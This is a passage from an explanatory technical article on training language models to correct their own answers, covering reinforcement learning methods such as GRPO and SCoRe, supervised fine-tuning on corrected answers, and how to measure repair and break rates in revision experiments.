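# Training language models to correct their own answers with reinforcement learning

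## What self-correction without outside help means, and the training it builds on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In self-correction, the model revises an answer it has already written. For example, a model that makes a mistake in the third line of an algebra problem may find and fix it on a second pass. It may also leave the mistake in place, or change a line that was right. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often each of these happens, and several groups have used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output, to make successful corrections more common.

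### Where the help comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside indication of whether that answer was right. On the second pass, its input contains the problem, its first answer and a request to look again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave this case its name. Other revisions draw on outside information, such as an error message from running the model's code, a web page that contradicts a claim, or a comment from a person or another model identifying the faulty step. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work by these sources of feedback and includes one that no real user has, the correct answer itself.

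An experimenter can accidentally give the model outside help by asking for a revision only when the first answer is wrong. The request then reveals the error, and correct answers can't get worse because the model is never asked to revise them. Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on this setup. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to choose whether to keep its answer without that help, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds.

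"Intrinsic" describes the conditions under which someone uses the model, so training can still rely on outside feedback. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assume that a checker scores every attempt during training, using reference answers or test suites, and that the model has no access to it afterwards. A model can therefore meet the conditions for intrinsic self-correction even if its training checked millions of attempts. The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, so most of the work concerns mathematics and code.

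### Policies, rewards and gradients

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) applies these terms to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the model's reply as the action. The notation $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ means the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each token could also count as an action, but Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole answer as one action, because the model receives a score only after completing the answer.

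Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to change a policy. It adjusts $\theta$ to make a collected set of example answers more probable, so the model learns by imitation and gets no score for anything it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the highly rated ones more likely. For some years the ratings came mostly from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. When a question has a definite right answer, a program can do the rating. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. It kept the existing objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

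A checker of this kind has no slope to follow, since a tiny change in the parameters does not make an answer slightly more correct. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, gets around the difficulty by differentiating the model's probabilities and leaving the reward alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

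Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for one sampled answer, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more probable. Each sampled answer's direction is multiplied by its advantage, $R-b$, so the update makes answers with rewards above the baseline more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise without biasing the result, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ therefore averages to zero over the model's own answers.

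The formula acts only on text that the model samples. If the model never repairs a mistake during training, the update has no repair to strengthen.

Most versions add a cost for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. Ahmadian and colleagues write the adjusted reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

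where $r$ is the raw score. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. An answer that training has made twice as probable as it was in the reference model pays $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Without the penalty, a policy that optimises against a learned reward model tends to lose coherence. The need seems weaker when a program checks the answer, and Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models switch the penalty off. It survives in some work on self-correction for a different reason: a strong penalty on the first attempt alone can hold that attempt steady while the second one changes.

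The baseline $b$ still has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model samples a group of answers, and the group supplies its own baseline:

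$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If only one answer in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

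GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the loss. When only the final answer is scored, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the rest. This matters later for judging whether a model's visible second thoughts help it reach a correct answer.

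### Two attempts as a decision process

So far each problem has had one prompt and one answer. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, showed how to turn such a problem into a sequence of decisions. The opening state is the problem $x$. The model's first action is a complete answer $\hat{y}_1$. The next state is everything so far with a fixed instruction $p$ added at the end, that is, $[x, \hat{y}_1, p]$, and the model's second action is a revised answer $\hat{y}_2$. A checker compares each answer with the reference $y^*$ and returns 1 or 0. The environment adds no randomness of its own, since the state and the answer together fix the next state. The construction extends to any number of attempts, but Kumar and colleagues concentrate on two and start from the objective

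$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}(\hat{y}_1,y^*) + \hat{r}(\hat{y}_2,y^*)\big]$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the checker's score.

In one of their examples, a number $n$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the problem asks for the remainder of $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$. In its first attempt, the model correctly reduces the product to $4\cdot 6\cdot 8 = 192$ but wrongly states that 192 leaves remainder 1. It then receives an instruction to rewrite the solution, with a note that there "might be an error in the solution above". In its second attempt, the model replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and arrives at the correct remainder, 3. The checker would score the first attempt 0 and the second 1 during training, but in use the model receives only the same instruction and no scores.

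The instruction says only that the first answer "might" be wrong, and it follows right and wrong answers alike, so it gives the model no information about which kind it has just written. The sample instruction in Qu and colleagues' paper instead says that the model's response is not correct. If that instruction follows every answer, it is equally uninformative, and it is false whenever the first answer was right. It counts as outside help if it is sent only after wrong answers.

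The two attempts are also linked, unlike attempts at two separate problems. The first answer is scored separately, and it is also part of the input for the second. Any update that changes the model's first answers therefore changes the mistakes it later has to find.

### Why prompting was not enough

The simplest way to get a second attempt is to ask for one, with no training. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They ran GPT-4 on only 200 questions, so the total drop is 13 questions, but the other results also show losses. Llama 2 dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% and then to 36.5%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the request changed the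 size of the loss for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, but none of the three wordings brought either model back to its first-answer accuracy.

Their explanation was that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it switched, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than fixed a wrong one. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view from the wider literature. They found no reliable success from prompting alone on general tasks, and they identified the bottleneck as the step where the model produces feedback on its own work.

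These findings describe the models of 2023 and early 2024, and they no longer hold as a general rule. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted five newer models to revise their answers without outside feedback. Pooled across the models, the revised answers scored higher than the first ones on every benchmark. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Results on other tasks were less consistent. Two of the five models did slightly worse on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its opening clue in about 99% of turns. The explanation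 for the earlier findings has held up better than the findings themselves, since in both sets of results revision helps roughly to the extent that the model can check its own answer.

The case for training also rested on the observation that models often have the knowledge a right answer needs but fail to use it. Kumar and colleagues point to models that can fill in part of a proof when they see the rest but cannot write the proof from scratch. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this more directly by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Some of the errors were as simple as "1 + 1 = 3". Fourteen open models without special reasoning training corrected an error in their own reply only about a third as often as the same error from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of that gap without any training.

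Planted errors are an easy test, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models do have some knowledge they don't use, but attributing their real mistakes to someone else seems to help them use only a small part of it.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, give a further reason for caution about small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). They showed each model its failed solution and the correct answer, had it write a hint that did not reveal the answer, and let it try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. They treat this gain as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot find its error when shown the answer is unlikely to find it without. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the final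 try included the hint but not the failed solution, so a model could do badly just by writing poor hints. The result is still evidence against the assumption that every model can already correct itself and only needs prompting to do so.

Training has since taken two routes. One keeps the attempts separate and applies reinforcement learning to the whole exchange of answer, instruction and revised answer, as Kumar and colleagues do with their method, SCoRe. In the other, the model writes one long reasoning trace before its final answer, so any re-examination has to happen inside the trace. Here the reward depends on the final answer and on a prescribed format. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question. As training went on, the model wrote longer traces and used the word "wait" more often in them, although the reward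 had no term for reflection.

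## Measuring whether the second answer is better

Whatever the training method, researchers first have to measure how the model revises its answers before training. This requires problems with an answer key, two attempts at each problem, and the same marking rule for both attempts.

### Four outcomes and what they add up to

First-attempt accuracy and second-attempt accuracy are the shares of problems that the model gets right on each try. The net gain, Δ(t1,t2), is the second minus the first. Kumar and colleagues also report movement in each direction: the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. Problems that the model gets right both times count towards both accuracies and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

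$$\Delta(t1,t2) = \text{share}(\text{wrong}\to\text{right}) - \text{share}(\text{right}\to\text{wrong})$$

Kumar and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, before any training in self-correction, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Revision repaired 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%, and 4.6 − 15.8 gives the net gain of −11.2 points. In numbers of problems:

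| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| First attempt wrong | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

Expressing the damage as a share of all problems makes it look smaller than it was. The model changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones, a break rate of 30%, and corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers, a repair rate of 9.7%. These rates are easy to confuse with shares of all problems. Kumar and colleagues set a 9.5% rate of fixing wrong answers beside a 15.8% "proportion of correct answers it changes", but the first is a share of the wrong answers and the second is a share of all problems.

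With $a$ for first-attempt accuracy, the rates and the net gain fit together as

$$\Delta(t1,t2) = (1-a)\times\text{repair rate} - a\times\text{break rate}$$

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula that replaces the break rate with the share of right answers the model keeps.

A large net gain can hide a high break rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, and one of the largest gains came from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Revision fixed 381 wrong answers and broke 44 right ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. But only 230 answers were right before revision, so the break rate was 19.1%.

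### A model that simply answers again

Suppose the model ignores its first answer and solves the problem afresh. Let $p_i$ be its chance of solving problem $i$ on any one try. It goes from wrong to right with probability $(1-p_i)p_i$ and from right to wrong with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$. These probabilities are equal for every problem, so the expected net gain over the whole test is zero.

Many answers still change when a model simply attempts each problem again independently. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the problems in a test and a 10% chance on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% on both attempts, but 9% of problems go from wrong to right and another 9% from right to wrong. Its repair rate is 18%, nearly double Gemini's, even though it corrects nothing. A repair rate therefore means little without the break rate, which is also 18% here.

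*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared real revisions with this baseline. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered 709 four-option mathematics questions and then decided whether to keep or change each answer. Over ten runs, four of the models showed no statistically significant gain from revising rather than answering afresh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising.

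The same models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the models detect errors. But a model can change wrong answers more often than right ones without detecting errors. In the invented test, if wrong tries are spread evenly over three wrong options, a model that answers afresh changes about 73% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. The ratio is about four because wrong answers are more common on problems where the model's answers vary. A sharper divide between easy and hard problems would raise the ratio. An observed ratio is evidence of error detection only if it is higher than the ratio that answering afresh would produce.

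### A model that revises only what it flags

A model with some ability to check itself can do better than this by leaving most answers alone. Suppose it flags the answers it doubts and revises only those. Its net gain then depends on five quantities:

- $a$, its first-attempt accuracy
- $w$, the share of its wrong answers that it flags
- $s$, the share of flagged wrong answers that it repairs
- $f$, the share of its right answers that it flags
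- $b$, the share of flagged right answers that it breaks (unrelated to the reward baseline, which has the same letter)

Wrong answers make up $1-a$ of the problems. The model flags a fraction $w$ of them and repairs a fraction $s$ of those. The same reasoning on the right answers gives the losses, so

$$\Delta(t1,t2) = (1-a)\,w\,s - a\,f\,b$$

The repair rate is now $ws$ and the break rate is $fb$. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) both give this formula in different notation.

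For an invented example, take 1,000 problems with $a=0.6$, $w=0.5$, $s=0.4$, $f=0.1$ and $b=0.5$. The model gets 400 problems wrong, flags 200 of them and repairs 80. It gets 600 right, flags 60 and breaks 30. The net gain is 50 problems, or 5 points. Now keep the model's skill at flagging and repairing fixed and raise only its first-attempt accuracy. The gain reaches zero where $(1-a)ws = afb$, that is, at

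$$a^* = \frac{ws}{ws+fb} = \frac{0.20}{0.20+0.05} = 0.8$$

At 90% accuracy, the same skill loses 2.5 points, because an accurate model has few errors to repair and many right answers to break. Revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the first attempt. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a model that repaired every error would lose accuracy overall if it broke more than one in 19 of its right answers. Training that improves the first attempt therefore makes it harder for revision to produce a net gain.

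Measuring detection and repair separately shows which one limits a system. Polat and colleagues had programs check chemical claims against reference databases and give the model the correct value whenever a check failed. Although the models had this outside help, the results can be used to test the arithmetic. The models got 22% of molecular formulas wrong. The checks flagged 82% of these errors and the models repaired 97% of the flagged ones, so about 4.5% of all formulas should have stayed wrong. The observed figure was 4%. Across different kinds of claim, the repair rate $s$ stayed between 80% and 97% while the detection rate $w$ ranged from 19% to 94%, so detection was the bottleneck.

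That $s$ was high because the database supplied the answer. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, told models only that their choice was wrong. Picking at random among the three remaining options would correct a third of the errors on average. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, but Mistral Large corrected only 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B only 16.8%. For those two models, flagging wrong answers more accurately would not have fixed many errors by itself.

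It is also hard to raise $w$ without raising $f$. Yang and colleagues tried three wordings of the revision request on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When they just asked the question again, the model corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and changed 9.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. A request that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that asked for criticism raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. The wording affected how often the model changed its answers, but there was little sign that it made the model better at telling which answers needed changing.

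### Sampling error on 500 problems

If the accuracies of the first and second answers were measured on separate sets of 500 problems, and both were near 50%, their difference would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. A net gain of less than about 6 points could then easily be due to chance.

Both attempts face the same problems, though, and a paired test takes advantage of this. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues used for their accuracy benchmarks, looks only at the problems where one attempt was right and the other wrong. If revision neither helps nor harms overall, each of these is as likely to be a repair as a break, as with a model that answers afresh. The test statistic is

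$$z = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{broken}}{\sqrt{\text{repaired} + \text{broken}}}$$

and chance alone takes it beyond about ±2 only one time in twenty. For Gemini it is (23 − 79)/√102, or −5.5, so luck can't plausibly explain the loss. Smaller effects depend heavily on how many answers moved. With 20 repairs and 12 breaks in 500 problems, the net gain is 1.6 points and $z$ is 1.4, which is weak evidence. With 8 repairs and no breaks the net gain is again 1.6 points, but $z$ is 2.8. (With so few changes an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. It puts the chance of a split that lopsided at under 1%.)

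Before-and-after totals may not be enough to tell whether a change is real. Reitich examines GPT-4's first round of revision in the 2023 experiments of Huang and colleagues, where the score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model corrected between 0 and 9 answers and made between 8 and 17 correct ones wrong. The formula gives a $z$ of −2.8 if it corrected none and −1.6 if it corrected all nine, so the published totals are consistent with either a clear loss or one that could be due to chance.

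*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same question again, from data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Using more questions reduces data noise, and pairing, which compares results question by question, can reduce it enough to reveal differences several times smaller. Neither kind of noise includes variation between training runs, so a paired test on one trained model can't show whether a second run of the same recipe would do as well.

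The break and repair rates are less certain than the net gain because each is calculated from only part of the test. Llama's break rate, for example, comes from just 230 answers, and Zhang gives it a 95% interval of 14.2% to 24.3%.

### How much the model changed

A net gain near zero can come from a model that changes nothing or from one that turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Two further measurements help to distinguish these cases.

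The edit-distance ratio measures how much the text changed between the first and second answers. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and Kumar and colleagues divide it by the combined length of both answers. Identical texts score 0. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, used the ratio to examine Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model whose net gain on programming problems was 0.8 points. Of its wrong second answers, 93% were near-copies of the first, with a ratio of 0.05 or less, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

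The answer-change ratio is the share of problems on which the final answer differs between attempts. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines it on normalised answers, so formatting changes don't count. It includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which the repair and break rates leave out. Gemini's ratio on MATH was therefore at least 20.4%, the sum of its repair and break rates. The ratio may not reflect how much of the text changed, since a model can rewrite a whole solution and reach the same number, or alter one digit and reach a different one. During training, an answer-change ratio that falls towards zero is an early sign of behaviour collapse.

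The testing software can also produce a ratio of zero. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo 3 7B had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and it got 533 answers right before revision and the same 533 after. The model chose KEEP 869 times. In another 432 cases, about a third of the problems, the software found no clear decision and kept the old answer by default.

### Equal computation

A second attempt requires at least one more generation, and a separate written critique adds another. Extra computation often helps however it is used, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same amount. The usual alternative is to sample several answers independently and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another's answers. On GSM8K, the debate scored 83.0% after nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote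 over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

A majority vote can't break a tie between two different answers, so the comparison needs more than two. Kumar and colleagues compared $K$ answers, each revised once, with $2K$ independent answers, taking a majority vote on each side. This comparison is only roughly equal, because the model has to read the first answer as well as write a new one when it revises. Counting tokens would be stricter than counting answers.

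### Weak first attempts

The zero baseline for fresh answers holds only if the model is equally likely to succeed on both attempts. If the second prompt is better than the first, accuracy rises even when the model ignores its first answer.

Huang and colleagues found that revision can appear to help because the first prompt left out an instruction. In the writing task they examined, the model had to work 20 to 30 given concepts into a text. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback step told the model to look for missing ones. When they reran the experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, first drafts reached 81.8%, and the same revision procedure lowered coverage to 75.1%.

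A first attempt can also score badly because the marking program can't read it. The model may run out of tokens before stating an answer, or state it in the wrong format. The program marks the attempt wrong, and a readable, correct second attempt then counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues tested eight pairings of model and task under two sets of prompts, and split the net gain from revision into changes where both answers were readable and changes where at least one was not. Revision appeared to do harm under the first set of prompts, which often led the model to run out of tokens while revising. It appeared to help under the better set, where most of the remaining unreadable answers were first attempts. Changes between readable answers were small under both sets.

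This may explain part of the large gain for Llama 3.1 8B. Its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K was only 17.4%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama 3 8B. If the model had answered the first prompt twice, independently, at least one answer would have been right on no more than $1-(1-0.174)^2$, or 31.8%, of problems. Its second-attempt accuracy was 43.0%, so the second pass must have helped in a way that another try at the first prompt would not. Because the first-attempt accuracy was so low, a better chance to state an answer is at least as likely an explanation as better reasoning.

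Kamoi and colleagues extend the requirement to trained models. A study that trains a model to revise its answers should also train it to give the best first answers the same resources allow. Otherwise, part of the net gain comes from undertrained first answers.

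## Starting from examples: supervised training on corrected answers

The most direct way to teach a model to correct its answers is supervised fine-tuning on problems that come with a wrong answer followed by a right one. Such examples are hard to find because people rarely write out a failed solution together with its correction, and the models of 2023 and 2024 seldom corrected their mistakes when asked. Most methods therefore build examples by combining answers that a model wrote separately.

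### A separate corrector

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, left the model that writes the first answer alone and trained a second model, the corrector, to revise its output. For each problem they sample many answers and score each one with a value function $v$. On arithmetic problems the answers are short programs, and $v$ is 1 if the program returns the right result and 0 otherwise. Any two answers to the same problem with different values form a training pair, with the worse answer $y$ as the input and the better answer $y'$ as the target. The chance of drawing a pair for training is

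$$P(x,y,y') \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y')-v(y)] + \beta\, s(y,y')\big)$$

where $s$ measures how similar the two answers are. The first term favours large improvements. The second favours targets close to the draft, so that the corrector learns to mend a draft instead of replacing it. When $v$ can only be 0 or 1, every pair improves by exactly 1 and similarity alone decides which targets a draft gets. As training proceeds, the corrector's own revisions join the pool.

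With GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, as both generator and corrector, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.6% to 21.3%. It reached 24.2% when the corrector revised only wrong programs, identified using the answer key. The three-point difference comes from right programs that the corrector broke. Only 8.6% of the programs were right to begin with, so it broke about 35% of the right ones. The pairing rule helps explain this. A right program can never be the worse half of a pair, so the corrector never trained on a draft it should have left alone. These errors reduce overall accuracy only slightly when 91% of drafts are wrong. With the same repair and break rates, accuracy would fall by almost 9 points if the generator were right half the time.

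### One model, two ways to build the data

Using a separate corrector means running two models. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH to test whether one model could learn from examples both to answer problems and to correct its answers. They prompted the model for many two-attempt exchanges and built training data from them in two ways. The first follows STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. Here it keeps only the exchanges in which the second attempt corrected the first, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the cycle three times. The second, Pair-SFT, adapts the pairing idea to a single model. It joins a wrong answer to a right answer for the same problem and fine-tunes once. They also ran each method with added right-to-right examples, in which both answers are correct.

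| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

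(The repair and break rates here follow from the published shares of all 500 problems.)

The best result, a gain of 1.8 points, comes from 27 repaired answers and 18 broken ones. McNemar's $z$ is 1.3, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Pair-SFT does improve on the untrained model, but mainly because the model learned to leave its answers alone. The number of broken answers fell from 79 to 18, while the number of repaired ones rose only from 23 to 27.

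Right-to-right examples push further in that direction. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the training examples are right-to-right, the rest are wrong-to-right, and the model can't tell which kind of first answer it has. If it keeps the first answer with probability $k$, the imitation loss is

$$-\rho\log k-(1-\rho)\log(1-k)$$

which is smallest at $k=\rho$. Kumar and colleagues evaluated their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token. Under greedy decoding this idealised model would change every answer if $\rho$ were below one half and keep every answer if it were above. A model with some ability to judge its work would fall between these extremes, but a larger $\rho$ would still make it keep more of its wrong answers along with the right ones. In the STaR runs, adding right-to-right examples cut breaks from 98 to 11 and repairs from 27 to 13.

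The mix of examples therefore determines how readily the model revises, much as the wording of the request does for an untrained model, but does little to teach it which answers need revising. It makes sense to add right-to-right examples gradually while tracking the repair rate and the break rate on held-out problems. If both rates fall toward zero, the mix has too many right-to-right examples.

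The idealised model doesn't explain why Pair-SFT made so few right answers wrong, even though its training data had no right-to-right examples. A likely reason is that the right answer in a pair is related to the wrong one only because both answer the same problem. The model can then do well in training by ignoring the draft and writing its best solution. Under greedy decoding, that is often the solution it has just given.

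### Old mistakes and new ones

A dataset of corrections contains the mistakes of the model that wrote it, and the fine-tuned model may make different ones. To see whether this mattered, Kumar and colleagues measured how well a model corrected two sets of first answers over the course of Pair-SFT training. The original model wrote one set, which stayed fixed, and the model being trained wrote the other at each point of measurement. Correction of the fixed answers improved a great deal on training problems and slightly on new ones, but correction of the model's own current answers got substantially worse.

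This is distribution shift, where the inputs a model is trained on differ from those it receives in use. A similar pattern could appear if fewer easily corrected mistakes remained, but Pair-SFT's first-attempt accuracy on the test problems barely changed, ending at 52.4%.

The same contrast appears in code. MBPP-R is a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Training Gemini 1.0 Pro with Pair-SFT raised the share it repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% that Kumar and colleagues reached with reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, where the model had to revise programs it had just written, the Pair-SFT model lost 1.8 points between attempts, while the reinforcement-learning model gained 12.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the loss amounts to three programs and is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for a shift is that so little of the large gain in repairing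 PaLM 2's programs carried over to the model's own. Testing a model on another model's errors can therefore overstate how well it corrects its own.

Edit-distance ratios also showed that the fine-tuned models made small edits to their first answers or none, whereas untrained Gemini sometimes rewrote much of its first answer. STaR's ratios were similar on training problems and new ones. Pair-SFT's differed somewhat, which suggests that the way it revised training problems did not fully carry over to new ones. Small edits could still change the final answer, and at least a quarter of final answers changed when STaR was trained without right-to-right examples. But the fine-tuned models generally tended towards behaviour collapse, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that fresh data from the current model can fix distribution shift without preventing collapse.

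### Collecting mistakes in rounds

Qu and colleagues had already built a method around fresh data, called RISE, which alternates between collecting data and training on it. In each round, the current model attempts every training problem one or more times in succession, and a better answer then replaces its next attempt. The better answer comes either from a more capable model or from the current model itself, as the best of 16 samples according to the checker. Fine-tuning then restarts from the base model on the data from all rounds so far. Each target answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward relative to the average for that problem, so poor answers count for less but stay in the training data.

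After two rounds of training in which a stronger model supplied the better answers, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3% on GSM8K at the first attempt and 55.0% after five. The second figure is a majority vote over all five attempts, so the difference is not a net gain in the sense used so far. A majority vote over five independent answers from the same model scored 51.0%. Voting alone could therefore account for 13.7 of the 17.7 points, and on MATH the two procedures tied at 10.4%. Revision helped Mistral 7B more on MATH, where five successive attempts scored 18.4% and five independent ones scored 9.5%.

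Including the learner's failed attempts in the training data mattered. Llama 2 reached only 34.0% on GSM8K after five attempts when it was fine-tuned directly on the stronger model's correct answers, with no failed attempts before them. Training on corrections of the learner's own attempts also worked better than training on the stronger model's data alone.

The method has not beaten plain voting when the model trains on its own data instead of a stronger model's. After one round of this training, Llama 3 8B scored 73.8% over five successive attempts and 80.7% by voting over five independent answers. Qu and colleagues expected that training on self-generated data would need many more rounds, or a fully online method, but they lacked the computing power to try.

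It matters less whose mistakes are used to train a separate corrector. Welleck and colleagues trained one on GPT-Neo's errors and applied it to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.8% to 45.0%, and training on GPT-3's own errors raised it only slightly more, to 45.9%. In both cases, an answer key identified which answers were wrong. Training a separate corrector doesn't change the generator, so the generator's mistakes stay the same. A single model that corrects its own answers needs new training data for as long as its first answers keep changing.

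### Imitation as a first stage

Since 2025, several groups have used examples mainly to prepare a model for another kind of training. For *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each MATH problem from the model they meant to train, then combined them into traces of trial and error. A trace has one to four attempts, each followed by a written check. All the attempts except the last are the model's own failures, and harder problems get longer traces. Traces with a single attempt serve the same purpose as right-to-right examples, since in them the model approves a right answer and stops.

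The loss covers the checks and the final correct solution but skips the wrong attempts, so that fine-tuning doesn't train the model to make those mistakes. The datasets are small, from 3,111 traces for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 4,614 for Llama 3.1 8B. Citing the failures that Kumar and colleagues found, Ma and colleagues expected these examples only to establish the pattern of checking and retrying, and used reinforcement learning to improve the corrections.

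Preference training is a middle course. Imitation shows the model what to write, while a preference pair also shows what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$. Let $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which measures how much more probable training has made a text than it was in the reference model. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^+)-g(y^-)]\big)$$

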